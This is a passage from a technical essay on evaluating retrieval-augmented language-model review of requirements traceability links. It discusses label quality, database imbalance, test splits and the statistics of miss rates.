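One can estimate how many prompts will change. Suppose the database has $m$ cases with a certain label, and the program retrieves the nearest $k$ of them. If a new case with that label is as likely as any other to be a close match, its chance of entering a given prompt is

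$$\frac{k}{m+1}$$

TVR retrieves three examples per label from about 1,900 valid and 200 invalid links. Each new valid link would appear in about 0.2% of prompts, and each new invalid link in about 1.5%. If the team added 90 valid and 10 invalid links, roughly a quarter of all prompts would contain at least one new example. In a new database that has only 20 invalid links, each added invalid link would appear in about one prompt in seven.

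Most of these changes will not alter the verdict, and some will correct it. The team should count verdicts that go from wrong to right separately from those that go from right to wrong. It also has to leave each case's own entry out of the search when testing that case. Otherwise, the program will retrieve the case under review with its answer attached, and the test will only show that the model can copy the answer.

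Niu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as the database grows, but they did not measure how growth changes the verdicts.

Explaining an old verdict requires knowing which examples the model saw. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a hazard-analysis tool that records the model, temperature and random seed for each run, along with digital fingerprints of the prompts and responses. They also report that one of their striking early results disappeared when they tried to reproduce it under controlled settings. A system with retrieval should also save the retrieved examples, with the labels they had at the time.

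### Changing the model

To measure the effect of a new model, a team has to send it the saved prompts, including the old examples. If the team searches the database again, the examples may change along with the model.

Niu and colleagues gave the same 16 examples to three generations of Claude. Their precision and recall figures show how many verdicts must have changed at each step:

| Change of model | Minimum flip rate, instruction only | Minimum flip rate, same 16 examples |
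|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Sonnet | 75% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 7% |

The true rates may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The examples seem to have brought the two newer models much closer together. Retrieved examples have not been tested for this effect.

A model with higher overall accuracy can be more dangerous if it also misses more. With the 16 examples, Claude 2 rejected most links and had 41% accuracy and 15 misses, while Claude 3 Sonnet had 91% accuracy but 118 misses.

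A hosted model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same, so a team may not know that its model has changed. Alturayeif and colleagues ran all their experiments within a few months for this reason. Regularly rerunning saved prompts would reveal such a change, and a flip rate well above the usual noise is a reason to retest the system.

### Consistency and correctness

When two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case differ, one of them must be wrong. A flip rate of 10% therefore means the two runs have an average error rate of at least 5%. But a low flip rate doesn't imply a low error rate. A program that answers "yes" to every link has a flip rate of zero under all five changes but misses every defect.

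Real models can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 short texts from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average scores of nine people.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

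The more consistent model's scores were far more generous and agreed less with people's scores. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The judges were small models, and a 100-point score is not a yes-or-no verdict, so the exact figures don't apply to engineering review. But a model that is consistently too generous would keep passing the same defective links.

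Wind and colleagues found a similar problem when they used agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence. When the models had only the question, their scores averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, where 100% means that every sample gave the same answer. Using different models did not fully solve the problem, because in groups of three, all three models chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of the questions.

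## When the database is small, uneven or wrongly labelled

A poor database can also make a model consistently wrong. If the program retrieves the same unsuitable examples whenever a certain kind of link comes up, the model is likely to repeat the same mistake, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

TVR's database held more than 2,100 carefully labelled links from one project. A team that is just starting may have 100 cases, perhaps ten of them defective. Such a database can have four faults, which affect the retrieved examples differently:

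| Fault | What the program retrieves | Do the similarity scores reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases overall | Distant cases of both labels | Yes, they are low throughout |
| Too few defective cases | Close accepted cases, distant rejected ones | Only if the team looks at each label separately |
| A whole kind of case is missing | The closest cases of some other kind | Sometimes |
| Wrong or outdated labels | Close cases with the wrong answers | No |

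Wrong labels are the hardest problem to notice, because the search still works correctly. A missing kind of case is nearly as hard to notice, because the program always returns the nearest cases it has. In a project where requirements share most of their wording, these can look close even if they concern a different fault.

### Requirements in an unfamiliar wording

Niu and colleagues tested what happens when the database lacks one kind of case. One of the project's four wording patterns is about whether a module receives a message. The other three are about implausible data, which they describe as a signal that equals a failure value, a plausibility fault that the module detects, or a signal failure that the module determines. For each link, the program could take examples only from the three patterns other than the link's own, as if the engineers had just started to write requirements in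 a new way.

Recomputed counts show that TVR missed 25% of invalid links (51 of 203) when the wording was new, up from 7% (14 of 204), while false alarms stayed at 10. That is much worse than the drop in accuracy from 98.87% to 97.13% suggests, and it casts doubt on Niu and colleagues' conclusion that TVR copes well with new wording.

| Wording pattern | Links | Accuracy | Invalid links | Misses | Miss rate |
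|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message received or not | 662 | 93.96% | 102 | 33 | 32% |
| Signal equals a failure value | about 980 | 98.78% | 68 | 11 | 16% |
| Plausibility fault detected | about 450 | 98.44% | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Signal failure determined | 27 | 92.59% | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| All four | about 2,120 | 97.13% | 203 | 51 | 25% |

Accuracy hides the change because 37 extra misses among more than 2,000 links take less than two points off it.

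Ranking the patterns by accuracy also puts the wrong one last. The last pattern in the table has the lowest accuracy because of two errors in 27 links. Seven invalid links are too few to judge the miss rate, since one miss in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

The model failed most clearly on the pattern about received messages, where it wrongly passed a third of the defects. Niu and colleagues suggest this happened because no other pattern covers lost communication, so every example came from the other type of fault. They don't report how many of the 14 misses in the main test belonged to this pattern, but even if all of them did, the missing examples caused at least 19 more misses.

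An engineer who judged the system by the quality of its alerts would have been satisfied. The model rejected 162 links instead of 200, so there were fewer rejections to check, and 94% of them were correct.

The prompt with 16 fixed examples, which covered all four patterns, had only 25 misses. That count may be slightly too low, because eight of the examples were invalid links from the same data. The prompt raised more false alarms, 29 against 10, but one example of each combination caught more defects than the closest matches from a large database that lacked the right pattern. When engineers adopt a new wording, a few labelled cases in that wording probably help more than hundreds of old ones. The old ones still help, since the same model had 113 misses with the instruction alone.

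### How many cases are enough

*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) mathematically analyses the effect of database size for a model that predicts from nearest neighbours. Adding retrieved examples to the prompt reduces the guaranteed maximum error faster than adding random ones, but only if the database is large enough. In a small database, even the nearest cases may differ greatly from the one under review.

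*ALLabel* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of database size on how well GPT-4o extracted details such as temperatures and ingredients from descriptions of chemical work. Each prompt included three retrieved examples. On one set of 696 texts, F1 was 83.2% when the program could choose examples from only 10 random labelled texts, 89.6% with 60, and 94.4% with the whole set. The prompt stayed the same length, so the gain came from better matches.

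In a review database, the number of defective cases matters more than the total. Suppose a tenth of cases are defective, and one kind of defect makes up 5% of all defects. A database of 200 random cases has about 20 defects and a 36% chance of having none of this kind. With 600 cases, that chance falls to about 5%. Filling the places for rejected cases in TVR's prompt takes three examples, though, and the chance of having at least three of this kind is still only 58%. With about 200 defects, as in TVR, the database is almost certain to have at least three of this kind.

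### Why balancing the labels is not enough

Early studies suggested that an uneven mix of labels did little harm. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that it had no significant effect on models that learned from examples in the prompt, but reduced performance by up to 15% in models trained in the ordinary way. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports that the mix mattered little unless one label had at most one example.

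Those studies changed the mix of examples in the prompt, whereas Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different group from the *SVA-ICL* one) made the database itself uneven in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*. A rare label then has fewer cases to choose from, so its closest match is usually worse. They averaged results over four tasks, such as sorting news by topic and reviews by rating. With eight similar examples, accuracy was 58.3% when the database was balanced, 54.0% when the most common label had ten times as many cases as the rarest, and 46.8% when it had 100 times as many. In the news task, the decline came mainly from the rare labels. Using 16 examples instead of eight did not prevent it.

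TVR's database has about nine valid links for each invalid one, so the ten-to-one result is the closest match. That result comes from tasks with four or more labels and mostly older models, so the loss may be quite different in a yes-or-no review.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues then tried the usual fixes on the most uneven database. Duplicating the rare cases until all labels were equally common raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.3%, because copies add no new information. Taking the same number of examples from each label, which is TVR's rule, lowered accuracy to 42.5% because it replaced close matches with distant ones. The rule probably does less harm with two labels than with five or ten, where most of the examples in the prompt have labels that are clearly wrong for the case.

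They explain the failure by comparing the database with the cases the model will face. Let $P_c$ be the probabilities in the database and $P_t$ those among the new cases. To make the database representative, a stored case with text $x$ and label $y$ needs the weight

$$\frac{P_t(x,y)}{P_c(x,y)}=\frac{P_t(y)}{P_c(y)}\times\frac{P_t(x\mid y)}{P_c(x\mid y)}$$

The factor $P_t(y)/P_c(y)$ corrects the mix of labels, and $P_t(x\mid y)/P_c(x\mid y)$ corrects the mix of cases within each label. Balancing the labels does not change the second factor.

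A database might hold 100 defective links, of which 90 lack a message and 10 belong to the wrong fault type. If the two defects are equally common in the new project, the links that lack a message need a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and those that belong to the wrong fault type need 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the database had no links of the second kind, the formula would divide by zero, and no weight could make up for the missing cases. TVR's rule would still put three rejected links in the prompt, all of them lacking a message.

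Gao, Zhang and colleagues estimate the correction within labels by setting aside a small balanced sample and searching for the adjustment with which the model performs best on it. With eight examples and the most uneven database, this raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.9%, less than half of what was lost to the imbalance. The balanced sample also uses up rare cases, which a team with ten defects can hardly spare.

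Newer models still have this problem. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, asked four open models whether German tweets amounted to criminal defamation. Like TVR, this task applies a written rule to reach a yes-or-no answer, and the proportions are similar, with about 13% of the 3,263 tweets being criminal. Each prompt had eight examples, four with each label, from a database with roughly 320 criminal tweets. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, missed 26% of the criminal tweets, and more than half of the tweets it flagged were not criminal. The worst model missed 57% of the criminal tweets.

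Retrieved examples were barely better than random ones in this test, and worse than a fixed set that the researchers found by trying many sets. The database had more rare cases than TVR's, so a shortage of rare cases can't be the main obstacle. The verdict depends on whether a tweet attacks someone's honour and how this weighs against free speech, and two tweets with the same insult can differ on both points. Balanced examples caught more criminal tweets, which favours them for a safety review, although examples in the natural proportions raised fewer false alarms.

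A team that tunes its instruction on its own uneven database can also build the imbalance into the wording. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a program searched for prompts that worked well on a set of labelled questions. When four-fifths of the questions had the same label, the resulting prompts found fewer cases of the rarer label than prompts tuned on an even set. This happened in all four comparisons, and the difference was clear in three. The paper recommends reporting recall for each label alongside accuracy, which would also have shown the misses in TVR's wording test.

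### Who decided the labels

TVR's labels are about as good as a team can hope for. System engineers helped the two researchers with doubtful cases during their practice round. The researchers' kappa of about 0.962 implies that they then disagreed on only about 15 of the 2,132 links. They settled these together by rechecking the requirements and the guidelines.

Only fifteen links were doubtful, but TVR made just 24 errors, so the true number of errors could differ noticeably if the researchers settled even some of those links wrongly. Measuring a system this accurate requires equally accurate labels.

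The labelling rule also differs from the instruction in the prompt. The researchers accepted a link if the system requirement correctly covered the message, signal, fault condition or diagnostic behaviour. The prompt mentions only the message or signal and excludes the rest. If a system requirement lists the right message but clears the fault code when it should set it, the researchers could reject the link while a model following the prompt would pass it. Most of TVR's misses were caused by the trigger message instead, so the mismatch seems to have done little damage. A team can avoid it by giving the model and the reviewers the same written rule.

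Few teams start with a set like this. The obvious shortcut, treating all of a project's existing links as valid, would have mislabelled 219 invalid links in the TVR project and left the database with no rejected cases. If these wrong labels were spread evenly, more than a quarter of prompts with three accepted examples would contain at least one. In practice, they would be concentrated in the prompts for defective links, where they do most harm, because the cases most similar to a defective link are often other links with the same defect.

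Careful labelling doesn't remove the problem either, because errors pile up in the smaller group. Suppose reviewers get 2% of labels wrong in a database of 1,900 sound links and 200 defective ones:

| | Labelled acceptable | Labelled defective |
|---|---|---|
| Actually sound | 1,862 | 38 |
| Actually defective | 4 | 196 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 0.2% | 16% |

A search for three rejected examples would then return at least one sound link about 40% of the time, which could teach the model to reject sound links. Only 234 cases are labelled defective, so a second engineer can recheck all of them much faster than the whole database.

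High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are judging the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and relevance. A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored the same summaries. Across the qualities scored, the model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average.

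Each crowd worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the workers weren't guessing, and both groups would have passed a routine check of agreement. But the experts' scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model's scores did. Both groups' scores varied with the article, but only the experts' also varied with the program that wrote the summary, and the scores were meant to compare those programs. Larger models agreed more with the experts, but none agreed more with the crowd.

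Only the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. Scoring summaries is also a looser task than checking messages. But the same thing could happen in a review database if, for example, junior staff label the cases and all read "covers" as "mentions the same module". Their kappa would be high and the examples would agree with one another.

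In TVR, the kappa shows that the two researchers read the guidelines the same way. Whether the engineers also read them that way depends on the discussions during the practice round. To check, a team can ask an engineer who took no part in the labelling to judge a sample of cases without seeing the labels. The sample should contain plenty of rejected cases, or the team will learn little about the label that matters most.

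### Conflicting and outdated precedents

When two past cases have almost the same wording and opposite labels, both labels may be correct, because one message name can decide the answer. But a reviewer may have made a mistake, or the rule may have changed between the two decisions.

A program can look for these pairs by listing cases with very similar embeddings but different labels. It should then compare their message names, fault types and conditions. If any of these differ, the pair may be fine. If they all match, the precedents probably conflict, and an engineer needs to decide which label to keep.

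Leaving this decision to a model is riskier. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system at Intel that stores users' corrections and retrieves them for similar questions. GPT-4o periodically merges redundant or conflicting entries. That may work for corrections about wireless networking, but in a requirements database, a model could easily merge two cases whose only difference changes the verdict. On 30 trivia questions, the stored corrections raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. Pelc and colleagues did not test what happens when a stored correction is wrong.

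Correct labels can also become wrong when the standard behind them changes. PROMISE, a long-used collection of software requirements, had labels based on an older version of the quality standard ISO 25010. Tang and colleagues relabelled it to match the latest version. They kept the old labels for security, performance and maintainability, which the new standard had not changed, and reduced the number of classes from 12 to nine. A program that retrieved cases from the old collection would have found close matches whose labels no longer existed.

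A rule change in a yes-or-no review is harder to spot because the old labels still look valid. Suppose the engineers decide after an incident that a system requirement must also cover the trigger condition. Some links they used to accept are now defective, but everything they rejected is still defective, so they only have to recheck the accepted cases. If they relaxed the rule, they would only have to recheck the rejected ones.

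Changing the instruction without updating the database would leave the prompt with a new rule and examples labelled under the old one. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, finds that enough examples outweigh what the model learned in training. This is useful when the examples teach the engineers' meaning of "covers", but if the labels are outdated, the model may keep applying the old rule, and adding more old cases makes this more likely.

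To find the affected cases, a team needs to store the date of each label and the version of the guidelines the reviewer used. It should also store the text of both requirements as the reviewer saw them. If the database only links to the current text and someone later deletes message 1 from the system requirement, the old "yes" becomes a wrong precedent even though nobody changed the label.

### Verdicts that return as labels

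A database grows fastest if the program adds every verdict automatically, but the model's errors then become examples for later verdicts. In the search for forgotten links, for instance, TVR wrongly accepted 73 pairs because of their trigger messages. If the program had stored these pairs as valid, it could have retrieved three examples of this mistake for the next pair with the same trigger message, each labelled "Yes".

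A new wording pattern would be especially vulnerable to wrong verdicts in the database. In the test with unfamiliar wording, the model accepted 586 links about received messages, of which 33 were defective. If these verdicts went straight into the database, they would be its first cases in that pattern, and so the nearest neighbours of almost every later case in it. It is not known how quickly such errors would spread or whether correct precedents would eventually outweigh them.

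Human confirmation solves this only if people also check some of the "yes" verdicts. If engineers review only rejected links, the database gains only defects that the model already catches. The defects it misses are never added as labelled cases, however large the database becomes, so the examples stay weakest where they would help the model most.

A team can store unconfirmed verdicts for its records, but the search should skip them until a person has confirmed the label.

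### Choosing which cases to label next

Labelling at random is slow when only one case in ten is defective. Active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people should label next, can save much of the work. In Chen and colleagues' method, the program uses a fifth of the labelling budget on texts that differ as much as possible from one another. It uses three-fifths on typical texts, the ones that would most often be among the nearest neighbours of others. The last fifth goes to examples that would give a good match to texts that still lack one.

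The table shows how much of each collection people had to label before F1 came within two points of the result with everything labelled:

| Collection | F1 with all texts labelled | Share needed, ALLabel | Share needed, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-organic frameworks (696 texts) | 94.4% | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| General materials (549 texts) | 85.8% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Chemical reactions (498 texts) | 90.8% | 8.0% | 27.2% |

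This greatly reduces the labelling needed, but the task has no rare defects. Labelling 5–10% of TVR's links would cover 107 to 213 links, and only about 10 to 20 of them would be invalid if the program selected invalid links at the usual rate. It might select fewer, because it mostly selects typical links, which are valid.

Vote-k, an older method of choosing what to label, also favours typical cases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues used it to pick examples from databases that people had already labelled. With 16 examples, accuracy fell from 60.0% with a balanced database to 48.4% with the most uneven one, almost exactly as it did with plain similarity. This gives little reason to expect vote-k to find rare cases, although the experiment didn't test it as a way to choose what to label.

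*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) addresses uneven classes. On one image-classification task, its method did better with 10% of the images labelled than competing methods did with 20%. Nobody has shown the same reduction in labelling for engineering requirements.

A simpler option is for the review team to label the links that a model flags. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 671 links in the TVR project, of which 185 were invalid. Checking 671 random links would have found only about 64 invalid ones. The flagged links also include false alarms, which show where the model is too strict. The team still has to label a random sample of the links that the model passed, or it will collect only the kinds of defects that the model already detects.

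Adding correctly labelled cases can occasionally make results worse. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of labelled texts from 15 to 20 on part of the first collection in the table, F1 fell by 1.4 points. The new examples improved extraction for six kinds of detail and worsened it for the other four. A team should therefore compare the miss rate for each kind of defect before and after it adds a batch of cases.

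### Constructed defects

An engineer can also make the missing cases. If a valid link is about message 1, replacing message 1 with message 9 in the system requirement gives an invalid link, provided that message 1 doesn't appear elsewhere in that requirement. A program could produce many of these from the over 1,900 valid links, and an engineer could check a sample.

The original link and the altered one make a good pair of examples because they differ only in the name that decides the answer. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) supports this idea. It compared sets of examples of the same size, and models were more accurate when the examples pointed to a single rule than when several rules could explain them. The advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

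Replacing a name is better than deleting it, because deletion could teach a model to reject short message lists. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares ways of generating extra training texts for rare classes and concludes that preserving class structure works better than increasing diversity. For a review team, this would mean that a few altered links with an unmistakable defect are more useful than many varied ones with doubtful labels.

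Constructed examples can also target a known weakness. Most of TVR's misses involved a trigger message that appeared in both requirements. An engineer could keep "RUN" in both, remove the message that matters from the system requirement, and label the result invalid. When a new wording appears, the team could write four examples that use it, one valid and one invalid each for setting and clearing the fault code. Niu and colleagues did not try this, but their good results with 16 fixed examples suggest that it would help.

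People can only construct defects they have thought of, and real defects may look different. The program should therefore mark constructed cases and prefer real ones when both are equally similar to the item under review. A miss rate measured on constructed defects may also be too low, because a swapped name is probably easier to spot than a requirement that gradually became outdated over several revisions.

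### A minimum similarity

Until the database has suitable cases, the program can pass any case without a close match to a person. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind in a system where several language models draft and negotiate requirements. The system compares each resulting requirement with passages from standards and technical references. If the closest passage has a cosine similarity below 0.60, the system flags the requirement for human review and attaches the passage.

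ArgRE uses the rule to catch requirements that a model has made up, so it compares them with documents rather than labelled cases. The 0.60 limit also applies only to one embedding model and one kind of text. In a project where all requirements follow a few patterns, almost any two might score above 0.8, so a limit of 0.60 would never flag anything.

Some evidence suggests that low similarity is a useful warning. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less certain of its output when the retrieved examples were less similar. In *SVA-ICL*, the study of vulnerability severity, accuracy rose with the similarity of the examples, though almost a fifth of the answers were wrong even with the most similar ones.

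A team can use the cases it has already labelled to set its own minimum similarity for retrieved examples. It removes each case from the database in turn, retrieves examples and gets a verdict as usual, and records whether the verdict was right and how similar the nearest accepted and nearest rejected cases were. It then looks for the similarity below which misses become common. Accepted and rejected cases need separate minimums because averaging their similarities would hide the most likely problem, a close accepted case alongside a distant rejected one.

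Comparing fields is a useful addition to a numerical limit. The program can refer a link to the engineers whenever the database has no rejected case with the same wording pattern and fault type. In the test with unfamiliar wording, this rule would have given the engineers all 662 links about received messages to check by hand. That is a lot of work, but it would have prevented the 33 misses in that pattern, provided the engineers judged the links correctly. The extra work would be temporary, because each confirmed link enters the database and the rule stops applying once there are enough of them.

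A similarity above the limit only means that the model has relevant examples. In ArgRE, when two draft requirements score above 0.85 (with a different embedding model), a language model checks whether they are redundant or in conflict. In a self-driving example, one requirement allows 500 milliseconds to combine the sensor data and the other allows 30. They cover the same task in nearly the same words, but a design that takes 500 milliseconds meets only the first.

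The lost-message question has the same difficulty because a single wrong message name barely lowers the similarity. A program that automatically accepted links above some similarity limit would miss these defects, so a team should use such a limit only to send cases to a person.

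## How to test the system before relying on it

Before a team relies on the system, it needs to know how many defects the system will miss among unlabelled links. It can estimate this only from human-labelled links. Some of these go into the database as possible examples, and the rest serve as test cases. How the team divides them can greatly change the estimated miss rate.

### Separating the database from the test cases

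Niu and colleagues tested each of their 2,132 links against a database of the other 2,131. This leave-one-out testing suits a team with few labels because every link serves as both a test case and an example. But the links share only 48 system requirements, so the database still held, on average, about 43 other links to the same system requirement as the link being tested. Stakeholder requirements also recur, as there are only 1,320 across all the links.

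Suppose a system requirement lists 40 messages and engineers have linked it to 40 stakeholder requirements that differ only in the message name. When one of these links is the test case, its nearest neighbours will probably be among the other 39. The model still has to check the message name, but its examples show how engineers judged the same system requirement.

Leave-one-out testing is fair if engineers will use the system to check new links to system requirements that are already in the database. If they write a new system requirement or start on a new vehicle, the database will hold no near-copies, and the miss rate from TVR's main test is probably too low.

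Alturayeif and colleagues describe two ways to split the data between the database and the test set. Splitting by link assigns pairs at random, which imitates filling gaps in an existing set of links. Splitting by artefact (any requirement, design element or test) keeps together all pairs that share a source artefact, such as a high-level requirement, which imitates adding new requirements to an existing design. They left splitting by artefact for future work, so all their scores come from pairs split at random.

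Their version of the artefact split keeps every target artefact visible, so in TVR's data all 48 system requirements would stay in the database. To imitate a new system requirement, a team would remove all the links to one existing requirement, test them, put them back and repeat for the next. This takes 2,132 prompts, the same as leave-one-out.

| Split | What the database leaves out | Situation it imitates |
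|---|---|---|
| By link | The link under test | Checking links in a current project |
| By stakeholder requirement | All links from the same stakeholder requirement | A new need in a current project |
| By system requirement | All links to the same system requirement | A new system requirement |
| By project | All links from the same project | First use on a new vehicle |
| By date | All links labelled after a cut-off date | Use over the coming months |

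A split by date also has to use the labels and requirement texts as they stood at the cut-off. Otherwise the database contains corrections made after that date.

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, gives an example from software history of how much the split can matter. Gurov tried to predict how soon programmers would remove lines of code from 120 software projects. The score was the share of pairs of lines that the model put in the right order, where guessing gets 0.5. Within projects, the model scored 0.71 when Gurov split the lines by file, but 0.61 when it was trained on past data and tested on later data. About half of its apparent advantage over guessing disappeared. Programmers often add and remove lines in groups, so a split by file can put lines from the same group in both the training and test data.

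No one has published this comparison for requirements links. The nearest evidence is TVR's test with unfamiliar wording, where the miss rate rose from 7% to 25%, but that test changed both the wording and the source of the examples.

### Choosing the settings on other cases

Niu and colleagues tried eight values of k with two distance measures, then reported the accuracy of the best of these 16 settings on the same links they had used to choose it. The best of many settings usually leads partly by luck. If all 16 had a true miss rate of 8% and their errors were independent, they would miss about 16 of the 204 defects on average, but the luckiest would miss only 9 or 10. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the bias in TVR's result is probably much smaller. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the Sentence-BERT threshold, which they also chose on the full data, but not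 for k.

A team can avoid the bias by choosing its instruction on one set of pairs and testing it on another, as Alturayeif and colleagues did. With their best instruction, GPT-4o mini found 78% of the true links in the tuning pairs from CM1, for an F2 of 0.70, but only 59% in the test pairs, for an F2 of 0.57. The tuning set contained only about nine true links, so chance may explain much of the gap. But a team without a separate test set would have reported the 0.70.

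Anything a team adjusts after looking at errors counts as a setting and needs tuning cases. This includes the instruction, the embedding model, the fixed examples and the minimum similarity.

A team with few defects may not be able to reserve any for tuning. It can divide its links into five parts, keeping links to the same system requirement together. It sets one part aside, chooses the settings on the other four, and runs the chosen settings once on the part it set aside. It repeats this for each part and adds up the errors. Every link is then tested with settings chosen without it. With TVR's data and eight values of k, this would take about 70,000 prompts.

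### How many defects a test needs

TVR missed 14 of 204 defects, or 6.9%. With a different sample of defects from the same source, it might have missed 10 or 20. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is one of many recent evaluations that use the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, it is

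$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 misses in 204 defects, the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. (If the project really had 219 invalid links and TVR missed 19 of them, it runs from 6% to 13%.) The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for rare errors. With no misses at all it has zero width, as if the team had proved the system perfect.

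A safety team may want to show that the miss rate is below some limit. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding no miss in $n$ defects would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.01:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

The team therefore needs to test the system on 299 defects with no misses, or on 473 with at most one miss. The whole TVR project had only 204 defects, too few for either test. Even if the system had missed none of them, Niu and colleagues could have shown only that the miss rate was below about 1.5%. A team with ten defects and no misses can rule out only miss rates above 26%.

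A good system will often fail such a test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 defects without a miss. A team that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a much better system or a test with many more defects.

Collecting enough real defects is hard. Finding 299 takes about 3,000 labelled links if one link in ten is defective, and about 30,000 if one in a hundred is. The team can add constructed defects to reach 299, but it should report the miss rate on those separately.

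### When the defects are not independent

These calculations treat each defect as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a team makes 299 copies of one defective link, each with a different message name. If the model can handle that kind of defect, it will probably catch nearly all of them, and if it can't, it will miss nearly all of them. The team therefore learns little more from the 299 results than it would from one.

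TVR's defects are not copies, but they share system requirements. If a system requirement mentions the trigger message "RUN", the model may make the same mistake on several of its links. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a grouped sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of defects per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If TVR's 204 defects were spread evenly over the 48 system requirements, $m$ would be 4.25. With a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), they would count as about 103 independent defects, and the interval for the miss rate would widen to 3–13%. The 1% limit would require roughly 590 defects instead of 299. Uneven groups would widen the interval and raise the required number further.

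In Gurov's data, nine of fifteen features seemed to have a significant effect on how long a line survived when the analysis treated lines as independent, but these effects stopped being significant once Gurov allowed for lines in the same project being related.

A team can make a similar allowance with a bootstrap. A program draws 48 system requirements at random from the 48 in the data, putting each one back, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the links of the chosen requirements and works out the miss rate, then repeats the whole process, including the draw, several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. This method fails when the data contain no misses, since every draw then gives a rate of zero. In that case, the team can use the formula above with a cautious value for $\rho$.

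### Error rates at a different defect rate

In TVR's main test, 95% of the links the model rejected were really invalid. That figure depends on how common defects are. If a team applies the same error rates (6.9% of defects missed, and false alarms on 0.52% of sound links) to 10,000 links, it can expect these results:

| Defective links | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
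|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 931 | 69 | 47 | 95% |
| 1% | 93 | 7 | 51 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 52 | 15% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows, because nearly all the links are sound in every row, while the number of real defects falls with the defect rate. If a project has already cleaned up its links, a larger share of the same system's alarms will therefore be false.

These shares are also uncertain because TVR raised only ten false alarms. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 1%. When 1% of links are defective, this uncertainty alone puts the share of correct flags between 50% and 77%.

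Precision, F1, macro-F1 and accuracy all depend on the defect rate, so a team can't carry them over from one project to another. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how they can also favour the wrong system. Two judges reviewed the same 1,000 AI responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
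| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has the better accuracy and macro-F1 but misses nearly twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses passed. Balanced accuracy does not change with the defect rate.

Balanced accuracy fits engineering review less well than it fits their aim, which was to compare how often different AI models misbehave. It gives equal weight to a one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate and the same rise in the false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 links of which 1% are defective, the first adds one missed defect and the second adds 99 false alarms. If 10% are defective, the ratio is one to nine. A team should decide for itself how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, so it needs to see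 both rates.

### Estimating defects from the model's flags

A team that runs the system on a new batch of links may want to know how many defects the batch contains. The share of links the model flags is a biased estimate, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with error rates measured on human-labelled cases. If $\hat p$ is the share flagged, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, the estimated share of defective links is

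$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat p-f}{1-m-f}$$

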